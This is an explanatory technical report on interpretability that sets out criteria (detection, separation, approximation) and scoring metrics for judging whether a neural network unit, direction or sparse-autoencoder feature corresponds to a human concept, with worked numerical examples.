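# How to judge whether a neural network unit corresponds to a human concept

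## Units, concepts and activation regions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A network takes in an image or a text as numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and produces an output such as the label "dog" or a prediction of the next word. Training sets the details of this arithmetic automatically, and nobody writes down what the numbers in the middle mean. Researchers therefore examine those numbers, singly or in combination, and report findings such as "this neuron represents dogs". Such a claim links part of a network to a human concept, and we need to define both before we can say what would make the claim true.

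### Neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from Bau Lab's teaching page *Neuron Interpretation*, the previous layer supplies the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives a sum of about 0.67. The function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron outputs 0.67. A second neuron outputs 1.57, and a third, whose sum is negative, outputs zero. The layer's activation vector for this input is therefore (0.67, 1.57, 0), a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

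A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. To compute the projection of an activation vector onto a direction, one multiplies each entry of the vector by the matching entry of the direction and adds the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector above, the projection is about 1.66. Many researchers suppose that networks store concepts along such directions and that the projection measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also give a reason to look beyond single neurons. In the residual stream, the shared channel through which a transformer's layers pass information, no operation singles out the individual axes, so a concept may just as well lie along a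 direction that combines several of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on another network's activation vectors. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers, usually longer than x and mostly zeros, and its decoder approximately reconstructs x from that list. Each position in the list is an SAE feature. In the basic version, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, each feature has its own weights w and a bias b (a constant), and its value is w·x + b if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which favours reconstructions from few active features. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input.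 Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores, but it still gives one number per input.

To judge whether a unit corresponds to a concept, we only need the unit to be a function that takes an input and returns a real number. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses this definition for neurons, directions and SAE features, and this report uses "unit" for anything that fits it. A neuron in a convolutional image network produces a value for each location in the picture, so researchers usually take the average or the maximum to get a single number. In a language model, a unit has a value at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the input is a token together with the text that comes before it.

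Which kind of unit to study is an open question. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools use learned features or directions, and few use neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, give as sparse a basis as SAE features do. The definition of a unit does not settle this question.

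### From a number to a region

Borderline cases aside, the concept dog either applies to a picture or doesn't, whereas a unit's output f(x) varies by degree. To compare the two, we choose a threshold t and call the unit active on every input x for which f(x) > t. The set of these inputs is the unit's activation region.

Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at zero, the natural choice for a unit that ends in a ReLU. Yan and colleagues instead count the top 5% of a unit's activations as active in their simulations. With a threshold at zero, the size of the region varies from unit to unit, whereas a percentile rule fixes it in advance. If a concept is present in 20% of the images, a unit under the 5% rule can cover at most a quarter of the images that contain it, however well the unit tracks the concept.

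A direction without a threshold has no activation region. The direction in the example above gave 1.66, so the input is inside the region if the threshold is 1 and outside it if the threshold is 2. In the space of activation vectors, the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction, and changing the threshold moves that surface along the direction. An interpretability paper that identifies a concept with a direction but gives no threshold therefore leaves open which inputs count as instances of the concept.

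A region's shape also depends on which space it is described in. An SAE takes activation vectors as input, and a region with a flat boundary in activation space can have a very complicated boundary in the space of raw images, because every earlier layer transforms the image before it reaches the SAE. Activation space may also contain points that no image produces. Anyone making a claim about "all inputs" therefore has to specify whether they mean all images (or texts) or all activation vectors.

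The choice of threshold is partly a matter of judgement, and it changes what a unit appears to mean. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. "Titanic" fits the Titanic neuron's activation region when the threshold is high, but something like "sea travel and machinery of that era" describes it better when the threshold is low.

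One argument for the high threshold is that weak activations may have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This gives a judge some reason to ignore weak activations, but less reason when the question is what activates the unit, because weak activations are as much a part of that answer as strong ones.

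### Concepts as sets and concepts as properties

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, distinguishes extensional from intensional definitions of a concept. This distinction matters here, though most of philosophers' long-running disagreement about what a concept is does not. An extensional definition gives all the things the concept applies to. For example, one can define "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth. An intensional definition gives the properties a thing must have, so a tree is something with a stem and roots, made of wood, and so on.

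In practice, most interpretability methods treat concepts as sets of inputs, whatever their users believe about concepts in general. To interpret an SAE feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They then check the interpretation by comparing the feature's activity with labels on further inputs. Because all of this evidence consists of examples, Zhang and colleagues explicitly define a concept as a set of inputs. Yan and colleagues define it slightly more loosely, as a function that gives each input a probability between 0 and 1 that the concept is present. If human annotators supply only yes-or-no labels, this function is equivalent to a set.

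If a concept and a unit are both treated as sets of inputs, we can compare them by counting the inputs that belong to only one of the sets. But this makes two concepts with the same examples count as one concept. Freiesleben mentions the known danger that an image classifier will tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background instead of by the animals. Suppose that every photograph of a wolf in a collection has snow in it and no other photograph does. "Wolf" and "snow" then pick out the same pictures, so a unit that is active on exactly those pictures matches both perfectly, and no score computed on the collection can distinguish between the two concepts.

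Here the two concepts coincide only because of which photographs were collected. A photograph of a wolf on grass would separate them, and a test on every possible photograph would include one. Other pairs of concepts cannot be separated by any example, actual or possible. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so a unit that tests for equal sides and a unit that tests for equal angles would have the same activation region among triangles. The set view cannot distinguish these units. Telling them apart requires looking at how the network computes each unit's value.

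Describing a concept as a set also leaves out what the concept is for. According to Freiesleben, someone who has learned a concept can do things with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. To test whether a network uses a unit in any such way, researchers need to alter the unit and observe the output.

### Starting from the concept or from the unit

People match units to concepts in two directions. Someone worried about a particular concept, such as deception, searches the network for a unit that corresponds to it. Someone who has just trained an SAE with thousands of unlabeled features starts with a feature and looks for a human description of the inputs that activate it.

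Yan and colleagues compare the second search to machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training looks for a network that reproduces fixed human labels. In this search, the unit is fixed, and the researcher looks through a list of candidate concepts for the one most similar to it. The search always returns a concept, even if nothing on the list describes the unit well, so the researcher can tell that a label is poor only from the size of its score. A search for the best unit among thousands has the same weakness.

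Searching for the neurons that match a concept and searching for the concept that matches a neuron can give different results. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, the concept "tiger" lies inside the activation regions of three neurons, and one of these regions also contains cars. A search that starts from "tiger" finds this neuron along with the other two, but a search that starts from the neuron finds "tiger or car".

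The mismatch is common in practice, at least for one kind of concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on concepts that mostly concern spelling, such as "begins with st". For each concept, they took the SAE feature with the smallest activation region among those active on 70% of the concept's tokens. They then mapped that region back to a concept, and recovered the original for only 0.3% of the concepts. Spelling is a hard test because its concepts nest tightly inside one another, so a small error gives a neighbouring concept. The figure may well be higher for concepts that lie further apart. The result is still a good reason to state whether a search was for the best unit for a given concept or the best concept for a given unit, since these are different findings.

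### Polysemantic units

A unit is polysemantic if it activates for several concepts that people regard as unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it in explaining why neurons seemed to be the wrong parts to study, and such cases did much to make SAEs popular. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

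Cammarata once accepted the explanation but now rejects it, arguing instead that a neuron starts with one meaning and expands into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw only the end state, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but adds that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

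Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by looking at how neurons affect the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which is right for both John the Ripper and the evangelist. The neuron's activation is negative on both prompts, so a region that included only values from zero upwards would miss them. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

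These findings make the mixtures look less arbitrary than they once did, though Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata, still report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The dispute matters less than one might expect for deciding what a unit represents. Zhang and colleagues point out that an activation region is a valid set whether or not a human word exists for it, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary. If English had a word for "cat face or car front", the Inception neuron would have a single meaning. English has no such word, and the claim "this neuron represents cats" is wrong about every car that activates it, regardless of why the car does so.

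### Why the claim needs a criterion

Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a wrong label does harm. A model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and an explanation traces the prediction to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", the cloudy areas a doctor would look for. But the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital leaves on its films. A clinician who trusts the label believes that the model has detected an abnormality in the patient's lungs, and may treat the patient accordingly.

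An honest researcher could easily arrive at that label. If most of the films with opacities came from the hospital that marks its films, the neuron would be active on most of the opacities, and nearly all the films that activated it most strongly would show opacities. The label therefore passes the standard "the neuron is active when the concept is present". A stricter standard would also require the neuron to stay inactive on clear lungs, and the label would pass that too if the researcher's collection held few clear films from the same hospital. The label fails when someone tests the neuron on a marked film of a healthy chest or an unmarked film of a chest with an opacity. The criterion behind the word "represents" determines whether a researcher who says the neuron "represents lung opacity" is claiming that it would respond correctly to those two films, even if the collection contains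 no films like them.

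## Three criteria: covering, separating and fitting a concept

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards that a label such as "lung opacity" might have to meet. They differ in which mistakes count and which inputs they are counted over.

Let C be the set of inputs that have the concept, and let R be the activation region of a unit or a neuron combination. A neuron combination is a set of neurons that counts as active only when all its members are active. Let X be the data domain, the part of the input space that the data occupy. R can fail to match C by missing inputs that have the concept (C \ R) or by including inputs that lack it (R \ C).

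Detection requires the unit to be active on every data point in the concept, so no data may lie in C \ R, but R can contain anything else. Separation also requires that, within the data X, the unit is active only on the concept (R ∩ X = C). Approximation requires R and C to agree up to a stated error across the whole input space, including places where no data lie.

To say how far a unit falls short, Zhang and colleagues use the symmetric difference C Δ R, which contains the missed inputs and the wrongly included ones together. They then weigh this set with a measure, a rule that gives every set of inputs a weight and gives all inputs together a weight of 1. The separation error uses a measure μ that puts all its weight on the data:

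e_sep = μ(C Δ R) = μ(C \ R) + μ(R \ C)

The approximation error has the same form, but its measure ν covers the whole input space:

e_app = ν(C Δ R)

Researchers in anomaly detection already score their methods this way. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) uses a reference measure to weigh the symmetric difference between the region a detector marks as normal and the region where normal data are dense. The data's density and a chosen cut-off determine the target region everywhere, but there is no such formula for a human concept, and this causes much of the difficulty with approximation.

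### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. The data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, where the concept applies, and the interval from 3 to 4, where it does not. The input space runs from −5 to 5, and for now we weight it evenly, so an interval of length 1 has a weight of 0.1.

A unit that is active below 3.5 covers the concept and therefore detects it. It is also active on half of the non-concept data, or a quarter of all the data, so its separation error is 0.25. Across the whole space, it is wrongly active from −5 to 0 and from 1 to 3.5. These stretches total 7.5 in length, which gives an approximation error of 0.75.

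If we lower the threshold to 2, the unit separates the concept perfectly, but it is still active from −5 to 0 and from 1 to 2, so its approximation error is 0.6. If we then add a neuron that is active above −0.5, the neuron combination is active from −0.5 to 2. The separation error stays at zero and the approximation error drops to 0.15.

On the current data, the combination is no better than the unit active below 2, since both classify every data point correctly. Suppose the data domain grows to include new data between −4 and −3, that the concept does not apply to them, and that each of the three stretches now holds a third of the data. The unit active below 2 is active on all the new data, so its separation error rises from zero to a third, while the combination still makes no mistakes.

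Ordinary classifiers behave much like the unit active below 2. As the survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains, they divide the entire feature space among the classes they know, so even an input far from all the training data is assigned to one of those classes. Open-set classifiers instead put a boundary around each known class and can reject inputs that fall outside all the boundaries.

### Weighting the inputs nobody has observed

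We chose to weight the line evenly from −5 to 5, and nothing in the data supports this over another weighting. The table shows how the approximation error changes under two alternatives. One weights the line evenly from −50 to 50, and the other puts half of the weight on the data and spreads the rest evenly from −5 to 5. The last row adds a unit that is never active.

| Region where the unit is active | Separation error | Approximation error, −5 to 5 | Approximation error, −50 to 50 | Approximation error, half on the data |
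|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Below 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Between −0.5 and 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Nowhere | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Stretching the space cuts the combination's error to a tenth, although its region has not changed. Worse, the never-active unit has a lower error than the combination under both even weightings. It misses the entire concept, but the concept takes up so little of the space that missing it adds less error than including a few blank stretches. If the measure gives the concept no weight, a never-active unit has an approximation error of zero.

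A small approximation error therefore does not guarantee a small separation error. But Zhang and colleagues show that if μ never gives a set more than B times the weight that ν gives it, then e_sep is at most B times e_app. On the line from −5 to 5, the data measure is five times as dense as the even one, so B is 5. The never-active unit reaches this limit exactly, with a separation error of 0.5 and an approximation error of 0.1. On the line from −50 to 50, B is 50, and the bound is nearly useless. Activation vectors usually have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the data occupy so little of the volume of such a space that an even weighting would make B enormous.

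Their remedy is to build the data into the whole-space measure. Let π be a probe measure, which spreads weight over regions that the data leave blank, and let α be the share of weight that stays on the data:

ν = αμ + (1 − α)π

The approximation error is then α times the separation error, plus (1 − α) times the error under π. Since the second term cannot be negative, e_sep is at most e_app/α. When α is one half, a unit with an approximation error of 0.075 has a separation error of at most 0.15, and the combination does clearly better in the table's last column. This bound loosens as α shrinks. On our line, the never-active unit again does better than the combination once α falls below about 0.09.

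The evaluator still has to choose α and π, and the choice affects which neurons score best. Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with overlapping concepts, making unseen points 0%, 20% and 80% of the total and selecting SAE neurons afresh each time. With a trained ReLU SAE, the lowest total errors were 0.0235, 0.0240 and 0.0089, but the errors on the seen data alone were 0.0235, 0.0274 and 0.0429. The 80% setting had the lowest total error and the highest error on seen data because the selected neurons excluded nearly all the unseen points, which made up most of the score.

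The same thing happened on real data, to varying degrees. For Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, more weight on unseen points raised the error on seen data from 0.041 to 0.066 with a ReLU SAE and from 0.019 to 0.049 with a Top-K SAE. For Yelp sentences, the error rose only from 0.170 to 0.178. The unseen points in these two tests were artificial vectors in random directions, with about the same length as real ones and the same angle to their average. Zhang and colleagues warn that such points may be easier to exclude than non-examples close to a concept. A probe measure concentrated near the concept's edge would probably have given worse scores.

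Open-set recognition handles blank space differently. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines open space risk as the fraction of the space assigned to a class that lies far from any known example. If "far" means more than 0.5 from the concept, then on the line from −5 to 5 the unit active below 2 has a risk of 5/7, or about 0.71, and the combination has a risk of 0.2. The combination's risk stays at 0.2 if the line runs from −50 to 50, because the ratio excludes blank space where the classifier is inactive. The ratio also doesn't count missed examples, so one has to balance it against the error on the data, and also decide what "far" means.

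### Activation vectors or raw inputs

In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the line represents a space of activation vectors. Their "whole space" contains every vector of the right length to feed to an SAE, whether or not any image or sentence produces it. Yan and colleagues instead define units and concepts over the network's inputs, such as images, so a claim about "every input" in their framework would be a claim about every image.

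Zhang and colleagues treat the two spaces as equivalent for language models. They rely on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that under standard training, different prompts almost surely give different activation vectors at the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues also made about 5 billion comparisons between the vectors of 100,000 prompts and found no two that were identical.

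This result is enough for detection and separation. Each text has a different vector, so we can give the vector the text's label without conflict, and the number of mistakes is the same whether we count texts or vectors.

The theorem does not settle the matter for approximation, which also concerns vectors that come from no text. It shows that no two prompts share a vector, but not that every vector has a prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues assume a finite vocabulary and a finite prompt length, so there are only finitely many prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^45 prompts of ten tokens, but even that many points fill none of the volume of a continuous space. Nikolaou and colleagues also mention a result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that some input gives each possible output. But that result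 applies to inputs that can vary continuously, unlike text.

This causes two problems in applying the criterion. First, a person can judge whether a sentence is about dogs, but has no basis for judging a vector that no sentence produces. One could give such a vector the label of the nearest sentence, but the unit would then be tested partly against that convention. Second, the number of possible sentences about dogs is finite, so their vectors have zero weight under any measure that spreads smoothly through the space, and the never-active unit would again score perfectly. To avoid this, one has to widen the concept from a set of points to a region with volume, as Zhang and colleagues do in their synthetic experiments, where each concept is a filled-in cluster in the plane.

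The equivalence is even weaker for images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to vision transformers, and the Imagenette experiments use activation vectors from DINOv3, a vision model.

Vectors that no input produces can still matter, because researchers often create them. In activation patching, for example, they replace part of an activation vector with the corresponding part from another input and observe how the output changes. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that in a simple geometric setting, enough such swaps will create vectors outside the natural range. Suppose that the natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) lie inside it, but taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9),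 which lies outside. SAE reconstructions often leave the natural range too, according to the summary of this work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), though the departure is sometimes harmless. A unit's behavior outside the natural range therefore matters to a researcher who plans to edit activations, but much less to someone who only wants to know which texts activate the unit.

### No errors, or few errors

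So far, approximation has meant a small weighted error. One could instead require the unit to be right at every point, so that a single counterexample refutes the claim. This stricter requirement has the clear advantage of needing no weighting. It would also carry over from activation vectors to texts, because each text produces one of those vectors, so a unit that is right about every vector is right about every text. A small weighted error doesn't guarantee accuracy on texts, because the vectors that texts produce may together have almost no weight.

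A weighted error of zero does not guarantee exact agreement. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a data domain from 0 to 2, weighted evenly, and a concept that applies from 0 to 1 inclusive. A ReLU neuron's region never includes its boundary, where the neuron's value is exactly zero, so no combination of such neurons can include the number 1 and exclude every number above it. A combination active strictly between −1 and 1 misses only the number 1, which has no weight, so both of its errors are zero.

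Nobody would reject a unit over that one point, so requiring exact agreement is sometimes too strict to be useful. But sets with zero weight can matter. Under a smoothly spread measure, any finite collection of inputs has zero weight, so a unit could be wrong about every photograph anyone has ever labelled and still have zero approximation error.

Researchers can prove some claims about networks for every point of a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits, the components responsible for a particular behaviour, and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study networks trained to replace parts of a language model with more readable features. They found that, in all five model families they tested, input changes that barely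 affected meaning could flip the dominant features. They then developed a method that certifies an upper limit on how unfaithful the replacement can become under such changes.

Both kinds of proof compare two networks, each of which gives a definite output for every input. Proving that a unit matches a concept would require something that gives the correct answer for the concept on every input. A short program can do this for "begins with st", but no such program exists for "lung opacity". One could train a classifier instead, but the proof would then show only that the unit agrees with the classifier.

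### Choosing a criterion

Detection alone is very weak evidence that a unit corresponds to a concept, because a unit that is always active detects every concept. This problem also occurs in trained SAEs. In the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest region that covers most of the tokens beginning with each letter. In 55% of cases, the region held almost all of the letter's tokens and did not fully cover any other letter, but it was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set of tokens. The region for "b" also contained tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". At that size, a label such as "begins with b" is wrong for most of the tokens that activate the neuron.

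Detection is still the right criterion for some uses. If a unit is used to flag deception and a person reviews each alert, misses may be far worse than false alarms. Detection also suits cases where one concept contains another. A good unit for "animal" should be active on every dog, and it would be odd to count its activity on cats as a defect when judging how it relates to "dog".

Separation is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a unit represents something. Yan and colleagues describe a common practical criterion: a neuron represents a concept if its activation successfully classifies it. On a given data domain, this amounts to separation. Its great advantage is that we can use labels to settle every disputed case. Someone sorting a fixed archive of photographs doesn't need to know how a unit would respond to other pictures. Raw separation error can be misleadingly low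 for rare concepts, however. If a concept covers 1% of the data, a unit that never activates has an error of only 0.01. Scores such as F1 and IoU correct for this.

The drawback of separation is that it allows anything in regions without data, which is why it did not rule out the wrong label in the pneumonia example. If the model will be used on films from other hospitals, the unit must also match the concept on inputs outside the data, and only approximation requires this. Zhang and colleagues also want approximation for discovering concepts that nobody has labelled, because if a unit's region extends far into the space without data, a new kind of input can fall inside it and be mistaken for the old concept.

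But to measure approximation, we have to decide where the concept ends, and the observed examples may not extend that far. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues count every unseen point as outside the concept. That is reasonable if "dog" means the dogs in the data. If it means all dogs, some unseen points belong to the concept, and a unit that is active there may be generalising correctly. Suppose that on our line the concept applies from −0.4 to 1, but the observed examples cover only 0 to 1. A neuron combination active from 0 to 1 would have an approximation error of zero against those examples, yet it would miss every instance below 0. Similarly, a unit that is inactive for a breed of dog absent from the data would score better than one that is active for it.

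## Scoring a unit against labelled data

Labelled data can show how well a unit detects or separates a concept. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that the evaluations in 19 published studies fit a single procedure, although they look very different.

### From activations to a score

The evaluator first runs the network on the probe data and records the unit's activation on every input. Each input also needs a label for whether the concept is present. Labels can come from an annotated dataset, from human raters, or from another model such as SigLIP, which estimates how well a phrase fits a picture. The evaluator then picks a threshold, often one that makes a fixed share of the inputs count as active, and sorts the inputs into four groups:

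| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| **Unit inactive** | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The most common scores are ratios of these counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of activating inputs that have the concept
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit
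- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all inputs on which unit and label agree
- IoU, or intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the number of inputs in both the concept and the activation region, divided by the number in either
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

A recall of 1 means the unit detects the concept on the data. Separation also requires a precision of 1. F1 and IoU reach 1 only when precision and recall are both 1, and they always rank units in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

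If every input has the same weight, accuracy is 1 minus the separation error. F1 uses the same error but divides it by the summed weights of the concept and the region:

F1 = 1 − e_sep / (μ(C) + μ(R))

Subtracting F1 from 1 gives (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN). The numerator is the number of mistakes, and the denominator is the size of the concept (TP + FN) plus the size of the region (TP + FP).

In the example on a line, the unit active below 3.5 had a separation error of 0.25. The concept covers half of the data and the unit's active region covers three quarters, so F1 is 1 − 0.25/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.8. This equals the harmonic mean of the unit's precision, 2/3, and its recall, 1. A unit that is never active gets an F1 of zero however rare the concept is, because its active region has zero weight and its error equals the weight of the concept.

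Some scores need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the activations a and the labels c rise and fall together:

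r = mean[(a − ā)(c − c̄)] / (σ_a σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations.

Suppose the unit active below 3.5 outputs 3.5 − x, or zero when that is negative. Its activation is at least 2.5 on the concept and at most 0.5 on the rest of the data, so its AUROC and AUPRC are 1 and its correlation is about 0.99. But its F1 at a threshold of zero is 0.8. An AUROC or AUPRC of 1 means that some threshold separates the concept from the rest of the data, but not necessarily the threshold in use.

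### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference between precision and recall with a neuron that is active only on pets. The probe data are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The label "dog" applies to two of the six pictures, "cat" to one, "pet" to three and "animal" to all six.

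| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot tell "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Only F1 and IoU single out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Their results appear here in this report's terms.)

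A label with high recall can be nearly useless in a real network too. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) examines a neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides a road. The neuron was active on 95.5% of the pictures of central reservations, but also on 85.0% of the other pictures. If 1% of all pictures showed a central reservation, seeing the neuron active would raise the probability of one to only about 1.1%. With the threshold raised to 60% of the neuron's maximum activation, only 2.9% of the other pictures activated it. But raising the threshold can only lower recall, so recall and the activation rate on other pictures have to be measured at the same threshold.

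### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling of units in image networks. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several image collections labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, with most labels marked pixel by pixel. The method treats each location in a picture as an input, so it tests whether a unit is active in the right place as well as on the right pictures.

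For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all locations in all images. They enlarged the unit's coarse activation map to the size of each image and marked every pixel above the threshold. For each of 1,197 concepts, they then computed the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with that concept, summing over all images that had labels in the concept's category. They labelled the unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, and called the unit a "detector" if that IoU was above 0.04. Such a unit can miss nearly all of a concept, so it may not detect the concept in this report's sense.

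Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues' IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that they don't justify it. Even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In terms of F1, the cut-off is about 0.08 and the best examples reach about 0.46. Few units pass the cut-off in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues rate as the most interpretable network. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, though as many as 37 units match "airplane".

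The fixed threshold explains some of this. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them has an IoU of at most 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. If the unit's activity were unrelated to the concept, its expected IoU would be at most about 0.005, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. Trying more than a thousand concepts makes a lucky match more likely, but luck probably doesn't explain most matches. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation vectors of a layer in AlexNet, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons and loses no information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If most matches had been luck, the rotation should have made little difference.

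This is good evidence that the matches aren't accidental, but it doesn't show that they are close. How close a match is at an IoU of 0.04 depends on how common the concept is. For a unit active on 0.5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that every active pixel lies inside the concept if the concept fills 12.5% of the pixels. If the concept fills 1%, the same IoU means that nearly nine in ten active pixels lie outside it, a precision of about 0.12. Bau and colleagues mainly use the cut-off to compare networks, and they report that the order of the networks stays stable at other cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.04 is defensible for that purpose, but Freiesleben is right that it is far too low to support the claim that a particular unit represents airplanes.

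Pixel overlap can also understate how well a unit classifies whole pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the analysis on a scene classifier, with an activation threshold at the top 1% and a segmentation model in place of human labels. One unit matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its peak activation distinguished the two airplane classes in ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 object classes, from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of airplane pictures that activate the unit above the threshold and the share of other pictures that don't.

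That does answer Freiesleben's objection, but less strongly than the figure suggests, because balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally however rare airplanes are. If both shares were 85.6% and all 1,000 classes were equally common, only about 1% of the pictures that activate the unit would show an airplane.

A unit may also get a low IoU because no single concept fits it. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection with compositional explanations, which are logical combinations of concepts such as "cat OR dog". There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method uses beam search. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes the procedure. The search scores each individual concept and keeps the best few. It then combines each of these with every individual concept, scores the results, and keeps the best few from the old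 and new formulas together. Because a short formula is dropped only if others score higher, allowing longer formulas can never lower the best IoU. A higher score for a longer label is therefore weak evidence until someone checks it on new data.

### Strongest activations and simulated ones

Most evaluators have no pixel labels for the concept they care about, so they usually show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label describes them. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection this way in 2017, with 15 pictures per unit. Among units that people found interpretable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

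Ratings like these estimate precision at a very high threshold. Replacing "dog" with "animal" cannot make any of the pictures stop matching, so a broader label always does at least as well. To notice that "animal" is too broad, raters would have to see animals that don't activate the unit, and they are never shown any. They also don't see inputs that activate the unit weakly, so they miss mismatches there. For example, they would accept the label "Titanic" for Cammarata's Titanic neuron, although the neuron activates weakly on stories of other voyages.

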